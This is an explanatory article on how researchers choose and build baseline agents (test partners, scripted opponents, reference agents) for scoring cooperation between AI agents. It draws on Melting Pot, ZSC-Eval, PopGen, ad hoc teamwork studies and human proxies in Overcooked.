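# Choosing baseline agents for testing cooperation between AI agents

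## What is a baseline agent, and why does a test of cooperation need one?

A baseline agent is an agent that the designer of a test supplies in order to score other agents. "Agent" here means a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot, a player in a computer game or a language model that carries out tasks for a company. These programs increasingly have to work with programs that somebody else built, and researchers want to know beforehand how well they will do it. Cooperation takes at least two agents, so the agent under test (the entrant) needs partners before it can be scored.

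The choice of co-players changes the test. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* that one agent's behaviour is part of another agent's environment. An agent that does well with one set of co-players may be useless with another, even though the agent itself has not changed.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action, given what it has observed and done so far. An episode is one complete run of the task, and the return is the total reward an agent collects in an episode, such as points for soups delivered in a cooking game. Programmers write some policies by hand, and many others come from reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many episodes and shifts towards the actions that brought higher returns.

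### A score belongs to a pairing

In a task with two seats, an agent has one return with this partner and another return with that one. It has no return of its own. To get a single number, the designer draws partners from a pool and averages:

V(agent; pool) = p₁ × R(agent, partner 1) + p₂ × R(agent, partner 2) + …

R(agent, partner) is the expected return when the two play together, or the average over many episodes. The shares p₁, p₂ and so on are the fractions of the pool that each partner makes up. V is the expected return with a partner drawn at random from the pool. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on agents that meet unfamiliar partners, uses the same formula and, as is usual, gives every partner an equal share.

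An invented example shows how much depends on the shares. Two robots have to pass each other in a narrow corridor. A quick, clean pass scores 1 and a collision scores 0. Partner X always keeps right, and partner Y always keeps left. Agent F keeps right whichever partner it meets, so it scores 1 with X and 0 with Y. Agent A slows down to see which side the other robot keeps to, then adopts the same convention. The delay lowers its score to 0.7 with either partner.

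| Pool | V(F; pool) | V(A; pool) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% X, 20% Y | 0.8 | 0.7 | F |
| 70% X, 30% Y | 0.7 | 0.7 | level |
| 50% X, 50% Y | 0.5 | 0.7 | A |

F and A are the same two programs in every row, and the designer's choice of pool determines which one wins. F's score always equals the share of X in the pool, so F scores higher than A whenever more than 70% of the pool keeps right.

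Equal shares do not by themselves make the pool fair, because the designer also chooses which robots to list. If the designer starts with one X and one Y, then adds three more robots that keep right and gives all five equal shares, the pool is again 80% robots that keep right. An even split between X and Y is not obviously correct either. In a building where four in five robots keep right, F is the better robot on average, even if every fifth meeting ends in a collision.

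A milder version of this appeared in the *JaxAHT* experiments. COLE, one of the training methods compared, was often the weakest across the whole set of partners. It did best with partners trained with IPPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning in which each agent learns separately, probably because COLE's own practice partners resembled them. Testing with only IPPO partners would have made COLE look better.

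Agents like F are easy to produce by accident. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, note that cooperative tasks typically admit many conventions that work equally well but do not work with each other. In one of their test tasks, two agents have to meet at any one of four landmarks. An agent that practises only with copies of itself will settle on one landmark and has no reason to learn about the others. Scoring an agent with copies of itself (called self-play, as is training this way) therefore hides the problem. Cross-play, which means scoring the agent with partners that were trained or written separately, reveals this problem.

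Cross-play works as a test only if the partners are also held-out, meaning that the designer keeps them from entrants until scoring. If the builders of F knew that Y would dominate the pool, they could switch F to the left and score highly without making it more adaptable. Teiletche and colleagues used held-out partners with hand-written policies. One agent they tested had trained only with partners produced by self-play, and it scored zero with its worst held-out partner in two of the four tasks. One of the two was Overcooked, a cooking game in which two chefs must put onions in a pot, cook them and serve the soup. The agent's training partners had nearly all specialised in fetching onions, so it had rarely needed to fetch any, and it put none in the pot when playing with the held-out partners.

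Reporting each agent's score with its worst partner, as they did alongside the average, is one way to reduce the influence of the shares. By that measure, A beats F by 0.7 to 0 in any pool that contains both X and Y. But one unusual partner can then determine the whole ranking, and the designer still chooses whether to include it.

Another useful comparison is with the best response, the policy that earns the highest return with a given partner. If 1 is the highest possible score in the corridor, F is a best response to X. Agent A is not a best response to any partner, but it still wins in the even pool. Best responses help show whether a low return comes from a poor entrant or from a partner with whom no agent could have done well. This ambiguity is one reason designers often normalise raw returns.

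A set of partners can also make it impossible to rank entrants. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which three agents each pick 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them picks 1. Suppose two of the agents are partners that each pick 1 a third of the time, independently. If the entrant picks 0, the team wins when exactly one partner picks 1, which has probability 2 × ⅓ × ⅔ = 4/9. If the entrant picks 1, the team wins when both partners pick 0, which has probability ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9. Every entrant therefore has the same expected score, however it chooses.

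If the entrant's builder instead fills two of the three seats, one agent can always pick 0 and the other always 1. The team then wins whenever the remaining partner picks 0, which happens two times in three. Wang and colleagues use the game to argue that an agent built to fill one seat may be the wrong one to copy into two. For the same reason, a test's description should include the number of seats the entrant fills as well as the pool.

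### The three jobs of a baseline agent

The baseline agents described so far have all been partners, but designers also supply agents as opponents and as reference points for scores. A try-out at a tennis club shows all three roles. Suppose the club wants to know whether a newcomer is good at doubles. It pairs the newcomer with a member, who is the test partner, an agent that shares the task with the entrant during scoring. The pair plays against a ball machine that runs a set programme. The machine is the scripted opponent, a fixed program that the entrant's team has to defeat. The club then compares the number of balls the pair returns with the number its coach returned with the same member against the same machine. The coach is the reference agent, whose score marks a point on the scale, in this case the pass mark.

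A single benchmark can use all three. Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments in the battle game StarCraft II. In one task, five allied units fight six enemies. The entrants control some of the allies, and the test partners control the rest, using policies from five different reinforcement-learning algorithms. The game's server runs the six enemies, which are the scripted opponents. For a reference, the researchers trained several standard algorithms in self-play, scored each with the same unfamiliar partners, and reported the best result.

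A poor choice of baseline causes a different problem in each job. Replacing the test partners changes what the entrant has to coordinate with, so it can reverse a ranking, as in the corridor. A stronger or weaker scripted opponent makes the task harder or easier, and at the extremes every team loses or every team wins. Replacing the reference agent leaves every entrant's return unchanged but can change whether an entrant passes, since one that passed against a weak reference may fail against a strong one.

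### Ad hoc teamwork

The practice of scoring an agent among strangers comes largely from research on ad hoc teamwork. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which applies the idea to language-model agents, traces it to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues stated the problem formally in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010). They give the example of a cyclist who falls and is badly hurt in a foreign park. Several strangers run to help. They have the same goal but no common language, and nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training. Stone and colleagues challenged the field to build an agent that could join such a group and be useful.

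*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists the assumptions that define ad hoc teamwork. The agent has had no chance to agree on roles or signals with its teammates, it cannot rewrite their policies, and the whole team shares an objective.

Stone and colleagues also proposed a way to compare two candidates, and it is V(agent; pool) turned into a procedure:

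1. Draw a task at random from the domain, for instance a football match against a particular opponent.
2. Draw a team of two or more agents at random from a common pool, accepting only teams whose expected score on the task reaches a minimum threshold.
3. Remove one member of the team at random.
4. Put the first candidate in the empty seat, run the task and add the score to that candidate's total. Do the same for the second candidate, with the same task and the same remaining teammates.
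5. Repeat many times. The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc team player.

Both candidates fill the same vacancies, so neither can come out ahead just by drawing better teammates. The threshold excludes teams so weak that even an excellent newcomer would fail with them. Candidates may have general information about the pool, but not about which teammates they will meet, so the original procedure is slightly more lenient than one with held-out partners. The paper concludes only that the winner is the better team player in that domain and over that pool.

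*RecBayes* (2025) still uses this procedure in a foraging game and a hunting game. It first runs the original team intact, then replaces a random member with the agent under test, so that the original team's score gives a point of comparison. The field has lacked a common pool of teammates. Mirsky and colleagues complained in 2022 that there was no standardised comparison between methods. Four years later, *JaxAHT* describes much the same problem, that researchers design their own sets of teammates and results from different publications are not comparable.

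Even with a common pool, V measures more than teamwork. MacAlpine and Stone (2017) showed this with simulated football robots in *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*. They built ten players: five with different top walking speeds, and a second version of each with poor teamwork. The normal players left the ball to a teammate who was closer. The poor-teamwork players still went for it and got in the way, unless the teammate was of their own type. With their own type, they behaved exactly like the normal version, so a match between teams of identical players could not have revealed their poor teamwork.

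Mixed teams did expose the poor teamwork. The experimenters split the ten players into two teams of five in every possible way, played each split ten times for a total of 1,260 games, and recorded each player's average goal difference. At full speed, the normal player averaged +0.204 and the poor-teamwork version +0.109. At 80% of full speed, the figures were +0.087 and −0.101. But the full-speed poor-teamwork player finished ahead of the normal player at 80% speed, so anyone reading only the final table would have taken it for the better teammate.

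To correct for skill, they used matches between teams of identical players to estimate how well each player should do on skill alone, then subtracted that estimate from its result in mixed teams. Afterward, all five normal players ranked above all five poor-teamwork ones. The correction is imperfect, since slower players tended to get inflated teamwork values, and it requires an extra tournament.

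All of this assumes that the teammates want the same thing. In a mixed-motive task, their interests partly conflict, though all of them can gain from cooperating. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of an introductory course, gives an example in which two friends choose separately between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If they choose the same concert, the friend who prefers it gets a payoff of 2 and the other gets 1. If they choose different concerts, both get nothing.

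Suppose the entrant is the player who prefers Bach, and half the pool always chooses Bach while the other half always chooses Stravinsky. An entrant that always chooses Bach averages 1, and one that always chooses Stravinsky averages 0.5, so the stubborn agent does twice as well by its own return. If the partner's return is added to the entrant's, the two agents tie at 1.5. The designer of a mixed-motive test therefore has to decide whose returns to count as well as which agents to put in the pool. Theory is of limited help because, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation, researchers have not yet settled on a formal definition of a cooperative agent.

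## How are test partners chosen or built?

Researchers have to make test partners like X and Y in the corridor, and the easiest ways of doing so give a poor test. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the usual sources of partners. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who ran the StarCraft experiments.) An agent that acts at random is very easy to make, but it has no skill and follows no convention, so an entrant has little to adapt to. Agents from self-play take only some computing time to produce, but they tend to turn out alike.

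Teiletche and colleagues measured how alike self-play agents are when each is trained from a different random starting point. They trained five groups of four agents on the task of meeting at one of four landmarks. On average, a group covered only 2.8 of the four landmarks, and in one group all four agents favoured the same one.

Designers who want varied partners therefore have to create that variety deliberately. They can write the partners by hand, train each one to a specification, or generate many and select a varied few.

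### Partners written by hand

The designer lists the ways somebody might play the game, writes a short program for each, and reserves the programs for testing. Teiletche and colleagues did this for four environments, with four partners in each. In one, Predator-Prey, two hunters share a field with three rabbits and two stags. A hunter can catch a rabbit alone for 0.5 points, while a stag brings 2 points but takes both hunters to catch. One partner chases whichever animal is nearest, and another helps with the animal its teammate is already pursuing. A third hunts only rabbits. The fourth hunts only stags, so it catches nothing unless the agent being tested joins in.

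Because each program has one known habit, a low score with it suggests a cause. Two of the entrants were trained with MEP and CoMeDi, methods that try to give an agent varied practice partners. The CoMeDi agent averaged 1.24 with the rabbit hunter but only 0.64 with the stag hunter, while the MEP agent averaged 1.05 with the rabbit hunter and 1.53 with the stag hunter. The CoMeDi agent had apparently not learned to join a stag hunt, and a single average over all four partners would not have shown this.

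With only four partners, each one has a large effect on the result. The average team rewards are for three entrants in Overcooked, a soup-cooking game. The first entrant practised with PopGen's partners, which a language model wrote.

| What the partner does | PopGen-trained | CoMeDi | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches onions and loads the pot | 36 | 11 | 12 |
| Loads the pot and starts it cooking | 341 | 81 | 242 |
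| Fetches a dish and serves soup | 53 | 141 | 0 |
| Waits at the pot, then serves soup | 53 | 112 | 0 |
| Average | 121 | 86 | 63 |

The PopGen-trained agent averages 121 to CoMeDi's 86, though both vary so much between training runs that their error bars overlap. The lead also depends on a single partner, the one that loads the pot and starts it. Without that partner, the PopGen-trained agent averages 47 and CoMeDi averages 88.

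A different problem is that the last two partners test the same skill, so the average counts it twice. They follow different programs, but both leave the onions to the entrant. The PopGen-trained agent behaved almost identically with each, putting about 5.2 onions in the pot per episode and starting the pot about 4.9 times. If the two serving partners shared a single place in the average, the PopGen-trained agent would lead by about 143 to 73. The researchers did not rig the pool, since the double counting works against their own method, but this kind of overlap is hard to see from a list of partner descriptions.

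The main drawback of this method is the programming time it takes. Every new game needs a new set of programs, and in a complicated game even one competent player can be hard to write. The method also misses any strategy the programmer did not think of. These four cooks, for instance, each keep to one job for the whole episode, whereas a person who saw that nobody was fetching onions would probably fetch some.

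### Partners trained to a specification

Melting Pot, a benchmark from DeepMind, uses partners trained with reinforcement learning. It consists of simulated worlds for two to sixteen players, some competitive, some cooperative and many mixed-motive. Entrants can practise in a world for as long as they like, but they do not meet the test partners, called the background population, until scoring. A scenario combines one world, one background population and a fixed number of seats for each side. The first version had about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) raised the number to over 250, in more than 50 worlds.

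Leibo and colleagues call the members of a background population bots, and build them in three stages: specification, training and quality control.

To specify a bot, the designer first decides how it should behave, then attaches rewards to events reported by the software that runs the world, such as one player eating an apple or hitting another with a beam. In Capture the Flag, a team game, the bots earned 1 point for hitting an opponent, 2 if that opponent was carrying the flag, 3 for returning a dropped flag, 5 for picking up the enemy flag and 25 for capturing it. They lost 25 when the other team captured theirs. Learning from these rewards is much easier than learning from the pixels on the screen and the game's own score, as an entrant must.

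Some behaviours are hard to express as one reward. Clean Up is a world for seven players in which apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty. Eating apples brings reward and cleaning the river does not, so everyone would prefer somebody else to clean. The designers wanted a bot that cleans only when others clean. They built what they call a puppet:

1. They train one neural network to pursue several simple goals. The goal switches at random intervals, and the network earns reward for following whichever goal is current.
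2. They write a short script that sets the goal according to events. For this bot, the script amounts to "if enough other players are cleaning, clean; otherwise, eat".
3. In the test, the script decides what to do and the network works out how to do it.

The threshold for "enough" other cleaners can be set, and it changes what the entrant has to do. With a threshold of one, a single reliable cleaner among the entrant's agents keeps the bot at work. With two such bots, each with a threshold of two, two of the entrant's agents have to start cleaning before either bot will join. Once all four are cleaning the river, one of the entrant's agents can leave, because each bot still sees the other bot and the remaining agent cleaning. If both of the entrant's agents leave, each bot sees only one other cleaner and stops, and two agents have to go back to restart the work.

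A single bot with a threshold of two is more awkward because it joins as a third cleaner when two would usually be more efficient. If an agent notices this and goes back to the apples, only one other cleaner remains with the bot, so the bot leaves too, and the last cleaner cannot keep the river clean alone. The best the entrant can do is accept three cleaners.

After training, the bots must still behave as intended beside agents they have never met, so Leibo and colleagues trained them alongside other bots. In a rock-paper-scissors world, they trained specialists in rock, paper and scissors with "free" bots that pursued the game's ordinary reward, as an entrant's agents would. Free bots usually do not appear in the final scenario.

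For quality control, the team ran each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots, typically including some it had trained with and some it had not. They rejected a candidate if it failed to bring about an event it had been trained to cause. This is enough to catch a bot that never learned its intended behavior, but not to rule out occasional lapses. A bot that departs from that behavior in one episode in twenty has a 60% chance of showing no lapse in ten episodes and a 21% chance in thirty.

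These checks matter because a reward does not always produce the intended behaviour. Teiletche and colleagues had a language model turn the same written descriptions of behaviour into partners in two ways. It either wrote the partner's program directly or wrote a reward function for training the partner by reinforcement learning. Another model then judged from their play whether the partners matched their descriptions. On average, the programs matched in 66% of runs and the reward-trained partners in 43%. In a foraging game, the figures were 61% and 13%. Human designers may well do better by adjusting a reward after watching its results, but even Melting Pot's designers sometimes replaced hand-crafted rewards with puppets.

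Training a partner takes less programming than writing one by hand, especially in worlds that a player sees only as pixels, where a script would first have to recognise what is on the screen. But every new behaviour requires computing time, and, as with hand-written partners, somebody still has to think of the behaviour first.

### Residents and visitors

Melting Pot scenarios also differ in how many seats the bots fill. A scenario is in resident mode when the focal population (the entrant's agents) outnumbers the bots, and in visitor mode when the bots are the majority. Some scenarios split the seats evenly.

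The right response to the same bots can depend on whether they outnumber the entrant's agents. In Allelopathic Harvest, players plant and eat berries, and berries of each colour grow faster when players plant more of that colour. The entrant's agents prefer red and the bots prefer green. In the visitor scenario, four of the entrant's agents join twelve bots that persistently plant green. The four cannot stop the bots, and holding out for red only slows everyone's harvest, so they should plant green. In the resident scenario, one green-planting bot joins a red-planting majority, and the entrant's agents should use the game's beam to keep it from planting too much.

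Broadly, a visitor scenario tests whether an agent can pick up the conventions of a group it has joined, while a resident scenario tests whether the entrant's way of cooperating survives a few outsiders. One resident scenario in Clean Up puts four of the entrant's agents with three bots that eat and never clean. The benchmark fills each of the entrant's seats with a separate random draw from the entrant's population, so the same agent can appear twice and another may not appear at all. A population that depends on one particular member to do all the cleaning is therefore unlikely to do well. In Agapiou and colleagues' version, entrants know the world during training but not the bots or how many seats each side will have.

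A high score in one of these scenarios does not always mean that the agent cooperated. Melting Pot's main measure is the average return of the focal agents, excluding the bots. In one visitor scenario in Clean Up, three of the entrant's agents join four bots that clean almost all the time and rarely eat. Leibo and colleagues describe the right choice as eating apples and leaving the cleaning to the bots. In a version of the game of Chicken, a lone visitor meets seven bots that always play the peaceful move, and the correct policy is to play the aggressive one. Melting Pot also offers the background population's return as a secondary measure, which would show whether the visitor's success left the bots worse off.

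### Partners generated and then selected

ZSC-Eval reduces the amount that the designer has to imagine. ZSC stands for zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a partner without any practice together. Instead of specifying each partner, Wang and colleagues specify a list of events and let a program draw random preferences about them. Each candidate partner then learns from the reward

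r_w = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here r is the game's own reward, φ₁ records whether the first event has just happened, and w₁ is the weight the candidate gives that event. In Overcooked, a weight of −20 on taking onions from the dispenser makes the candidate avoid fetching onions, and a weight of +10 makes it favor fetching them. Every weight is between −20 and 20, and at most three are nonzero, which rules out very strange candidates. The sum includes the game's own reward so that a candidate with odd preferences still tries to serve soup and does not sabotage the kitchen.

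The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Draw a set of weights at random, which gives one candidate its reward function.
2. Train the candidate together with a teammate who receives only the game's own reward. The teammate learns to work around the candidate's habits and so becomes an approximate best response to it. If the two cannot deliver a single soup together, discard the candidate.
3. Run the pair and count how often each event happens for the best response. The counts form a list, θ.
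4. Repeat for many candidates, then select a group whose best responses differ from each other as much as possible.
5. Add earlier saved versions of the selected partners, from the point in training when they scored about half as much with their best responses. These stand in for less skilled partners.

Step 4 compares the best responses because, as the two serving cooks in the table showed, partners can look different and still ask for the same behaviour. The measure is best-response diversity, or BR-Div. For each pair of partners i and j, it multiplies their lists entry by entry and adds up the results, written θᵢ·θⱼ. These sums fill a square table K, and BR-Div is the determinant of K. For two partners the determinant is

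BR-Div = (θ₁·θ₁) × (θ₂·θ₂) − (θ₁·θ₂)²

It equals zero when one list is a multiple of the other and grows as the lists point in different directions. Take three invented cooks and count just two events:

| Partner | Onions its best response loads | Soups its best response serves |
|---|---|---|
| P, who serves every soup | 6 | 0 |
| Q, who serves every other soup | 6 | 1 |
| R, who loads every onion | 0 | 2 |

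For P and Q, the three sums are 36, 37 and 36, so BR-Div is 36 × 37 − 36² = 36. For P and R, the sums are 36, 4 and 0, so BR-Div is 36 × 4 − 0² = 144. For Q and R, they are 37, 4 and 2, so BR-Div is 37 × 4 − 2² = 144. A designer choosing two partners should therefore include R. If the partners were P and Q, an entrant could do fairly well by only loading onions.

It is easy to check every pair of three candidates, but there are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 12 partners from 60. ZSC-Eval therefore draws random groups using a determinantal point process, which makes a group's chance of selection proportional to its determinant. With the three candidates here, it would draw P and Q one time in nine, and each of the other pairs four times in nine. The program draws many groups and keeps the one with the highest BR-Div.

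The measure cannot rank groups that contain more partners than there are kinds of event on the list, because the determinant for every such group is zero. With two kinds of event, for example, any group of three partners scores zero, however different the partners are.

Worse, BR-Div cannot detect differences that the events do not record. Suppose we applied it to the corridor and counted only clean passes and collisions. The best response to X keeps right and the best response to Y keeps left, but both produce one clean pass and no collisions. BR-Div would be zero, and the two partners that mattered most would look redundant. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the event list takes careful handcrafting and may not cover the partners an agent will meet in use.

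ZSC-Eval rates the resource demands of its method as low, and the designer doesn't have to write policies. But the method still required training a pair of agents for each of up to 194 candidates to produce at most 30 test partners per kitchen. The trained best responses are also useful for scoring entrants, and ZSC-Eval's measure, BR-Prox, is based on comparing an entrant's score with theirs.

### A recent example

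The procedure is still in use. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, studied cooks who can see only the part of the kitchen around them, so their partner is often out of sight. For their main game, Burrito, they defined nine preferences about activities such as washing plates or taking rice, and grouped them into three categories. Within a category, a candidate either likes or dislikes each of the three activities, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 candidates per category and 24 in all. For Overcooked, they used the ZSC-Eval event list and drew 60 candidates.

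From each pool, Yang and colleagues selected the group of 12 partners with the largest logarithm of the determinant, which is also the group with the largest determinant. They made one sensible change to ZSC-Eval's formula, which uses raw event counts, so a frequent event can outweigh a rare one that matters more. They first divided each count by the highest count for that event among all the candidates.

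They also tested every pairing in both role orders. The two cooks start in different places, and when each sees only its own surroundings, its starting place affects what it knows about the other, so an entrant might do well from one side of the kitchen and badly from the other. Each evaluation ran five episodes with each of the 12 partners in each order, for a total of 120.

### Do the partners favour entrants that trained with similar ones?

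An entrant may have an advantage if it practised with partners built the same way as the test partners. Holding out the individual test partners from its training does not remove this advantage. Wang and colleagues found that populations trained by the same method learned similar behaviour even when their random starting points, training settings and network designs differed. An entrant that practised with one such population has therefore already encountered behaviour similar to that of the others.

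ZSC-Eval compared sets of test partners by using each set to rank five training methods in two Overcooked kitchens, then checking the rankings against one from human players. The methods differ mainly in their practice partners. FCP uses self-play agents saved at several stages of training. MEP rewards its practice partners for acting differently from each other, and COLE adds to its pool of practice partners as training goes on. HSP uses MEP agents and partners with random preferences over game events, which are much like ZSC-Eval's own test partners. In the table, 1 is the best rank. The last column measures agreement with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

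| Kitchen and test partners | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring: people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| Coordination Ring: ZSC-Eval | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring: self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit: people | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| Counter Circuit: ZSC-Eval | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Counter Circuit: self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

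The choice of partners clearly affects how entrants rank. In Counter Circuit, COLE came first with self-play partners and fourth with people, while HSP came fourth with self-play partners and first with people. A shared training method is not enough to explain this, because the self-play entrant and FCP should then have gained most from self-play partners. The self-play entrant came last in every row, and FCP never ranked higher with self-play partners than with people. COLE did gain, as it did with IPPO partners in the *JaxAHT* experiments. Entrants seem to benefit from having practised with similar behaviour and learned to respond to it, and the name of the training method is only a rough guide to whether they have.

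The objection applies to ZSC-Eval as well. HSP's practice partners are the most similar to ZSC-Eval's test partners, and HSP ranked first 48% of the time across all the kitchens and population sizes tested, followed by MEP at 30%. Wang and colleagues point out that they select partners differently from HSP and restrict the preferences more tightly, but both methods still use the same sort of reward function.

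The human results limit how much of an advantage HSP can be getting from familiar partners. In Counter Circuit, HSP ranked first with both ZSC-Eval's partners and people. In Coordination Ring, it ranked one place higher with ZSC-Eval's partners than with people. It also had no clear lead in a football game, where it scored 0.80 and a method called TrajeDi scored 0.81. So HSP may simply be a good method, perhaps helped a little by familiar partners. Five methods in two kitchens are too small a sample to tell, since swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five lowers the agreement from 1.00 to 0.90.

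PopGen has a similar weakness, because its practice partners and all sixteen of its test partners are programs. A language model wrote the practice partners. People specified the test partners without one, and Teiletche and colleagues never showed the test behaviours to the language model, so it could not have copied them. The two sets may still resemble each other, though, because scripted players may be more regular than trained ones. When the researchers replaced the scripted practice partners with reward-trained versions of the same behaviours, the entrants did worse in all four environments. The researchers attribute this to the scripts following their descriptions more faithfully. But the entrants would also have done worse if practising with scripts had simply made them used to scripted play, and a test with only scripted partners cannot separate the two explanations.

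Melting Pot offers weak evidence in the other direction. Many of its bots learned with A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that was also one of the three main algorithms Leibo and colleagues tested. A3C did worse on average than the other two. But the bots learned from special rewards for particular events, so they may not have behaved much like the A3C agents being tested.

The best available answer to the objection is to test with partners built in a different way. In the study by Yang and colleagues, none of the seven methods compared in Burrito practised with event-preference partners, so none had HSP's possible advantage. Yang and colleagues' own method scored highest in all four kitchens. It also scored highest of three methods in a Melting Pot mining game, where the test partners were official bots built by others. Because the method led with two unrelated kinds of partner,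 its lead is harder to attribute to familiarity, although the game changed along with the partners.

For a direct test, an experimenter would keep the game fixed, train one entrant with scripted partners and another with reward-trained partners, and then score both with held-out partners of each kind. If each entrant won with the kind of partner it had trained with, the ranking would depend on familiarity. If the same entrant won both times, it would probably be the better teammate, at least for partners of those two kinds. PopGen's experiment already covers half of this design but lacks reward-trained test partners.

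## Can a model of a person stand in for a person?

Many researchers want agents that cooperate with people, and the obvious test partner for such an agent is a person. For ZSC-Eval, Wang and colleagues paid 145 people about 59 yuan each to play 14 one-minute games, which gave every tested agent 145 games in each of two Overcooked kitchens. Their standard evaluation uses software partners and gives an agent 5,000 games in a kitchen of the same kind.

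The payments came to roughly 8,500 yuan, so the main obstacle is repeating the sessions rather than paying for them. A team may train dozens of versions of an agent before settling on one, and each version would need its own sessions. Later sessions would also differ somewhat from earlier ones, because new players have different habits and returning players have had practice. Researchers who work with Overcooked therefore often use a human proxy, a model trained on records of human play.

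### Copying recorded play

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the proxy that much later work on Overcooked has followed. They used behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict what a person did next. The model is a small neural network that gives each of the game's six actions a probability, and training adjusts the network to reduce

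loss = −average of log p(the action the person took)

over all the recorded moments. If the network gives the person's action a probability of 0.9, that moment contributes 0.11 to the average. At a probability of 0.5, it contributes 0.69. The formula has no term for soups delivered, so a clone gets credit only for matching the records.

The researchers made the proxy in three steps:

1. They recruited pairs of people online, recorded them playing in five kitchens, and kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They threw out games that ended early and games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could have managed alone.
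2. They divided each kitchen's games at random into two groups and trained separate clones on each group.
3. They used a clone from one group as a practice partner for entrants. A clone from the other group became the human proxy, which was kept for the test.

Because of the first step, the proxy imitates only people who already cooperated tolerably well.

When the researchers paired the clones with copies of themselves, most scored about as well as an average person in three of the kitchens. They did much worse in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make and serve a soup alone, and in Counter Circuit, where the best plan is to pass onions across a long counter. Some clones also got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that a clone takes a random action after three steps in the same position.

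*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still trains its test proxies on 30% of these records, which is five games per kitchen, except in Forced Coordination, where it is three. Each game has two players, so a proxy reflects the habits of at most ten people.

### Do proxies and people rank entrants alike?

Carroll and colleagues trained one agent with the first clone, and others with copies of themselves or in a small population of agents. The clone-trained agent did far better with the proxy than the others did. The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The clone-trained agent again did best overall, but it led in only three kitchens and was about level with the best alternative in the other two. Testing with the proxy had therefore picked out the best agent but overstated its lead.

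Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by adapting. In one cramped kitchen, the self-play agents kept taking a particular route to the serving counter even when somebody was standing in it. People could learn to keep out of the way, but the proxy could not learn during a game. Inflexible agents therefore score worse with a proxy like this one than with people. Familiarity may also have contributed, since the practice clone and the proxy came from the same group of players and the same training procedure.

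Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested a method that gets no such help. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), trains an agent with 32 self-play partners, each saved at the start, middle and end of its own training. They compared FCP with plain self-play, with population play (32 agents that practise together) and with an agent trained with a human clone, as in Carroll and colleagues' study. The test used three held-out populations:

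- a human proxy, cloned from half of a new set of records with five games per kitchen;
- 60 self-play agents that differed in random starting point, network design and amount of training;
- five untrained agents, which act more or less at random.

Strouse and colleagues tested five agents of each type, and each agent played 10 episodes per kitchen with every partner. The five agents came from separate training runs, except in population play, where all five came from a single population. FCP came first with all three populations. The average number of soups delivered per episode also shows how much FCP depended on practice with the earlier, less skilled versions of its partners:

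| Test partners | FCP | FCP without earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| 60 self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The three populations are not fully independent, because the five untrained agents also belong to the group of 60, and both groups resemble FCP's practice partners. Only the proxy was built differently, and it should have favoured the clone-trained agent, so FCP's win with the proxy is the most informative of its three wins.

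The researchers then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each, with agents from every training method. The human results matched the proxy's on the main comparisons. FCP delivered the most soups, the clone-trained agent beat self-play, and removing the earlier versions made FCP significantly worse. But the human trial found no clear difference in deliveries between the clone-trained agent and population play, so the order of the middle-ranked methods remains uncertain. People did report a clear preference for the clone-trained agent over population play, which no proxy could have measured.

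Although the proxy was held out from training, it also played a small part in designing FCP. Strouse and colleagues tried between 4 and 128 practice partners, and settled on 32 because the score with the proxy levelled off there. Using the proxy this way probably made little difference, since the scores with 32, 64 and 128 partners were 10.6, 10.4 and 10.8, but it is one more reason to finish with a human trial.

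ZSC-Eval's human study gives a closer comparison of rankings. Wang and colleagues recruited 152 people through a university platform and obtained valid data from 145, of whom 70 had played the commercial version of Overcooked. Everyone played with seven agents in two kitchens. The researchers randomised the order of the kitchens and agents, and players could tell the agents apart only by hat colour. Players also ranked the agents by how well they cooperated, and these rankings were generally consistent with the scores.

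The published comparison covers five of the seven agents. The agreement between the human proxy's ranking and the human ranking was 0.90 in Coordination Ring, level with ZSC-Eval's generated partners, but only 0.60 in Counter Circuit, well below them. With only five agents, an agreement of 0.60 is weak evidence, because 21 of the 120 possible rankings would score at least that high.

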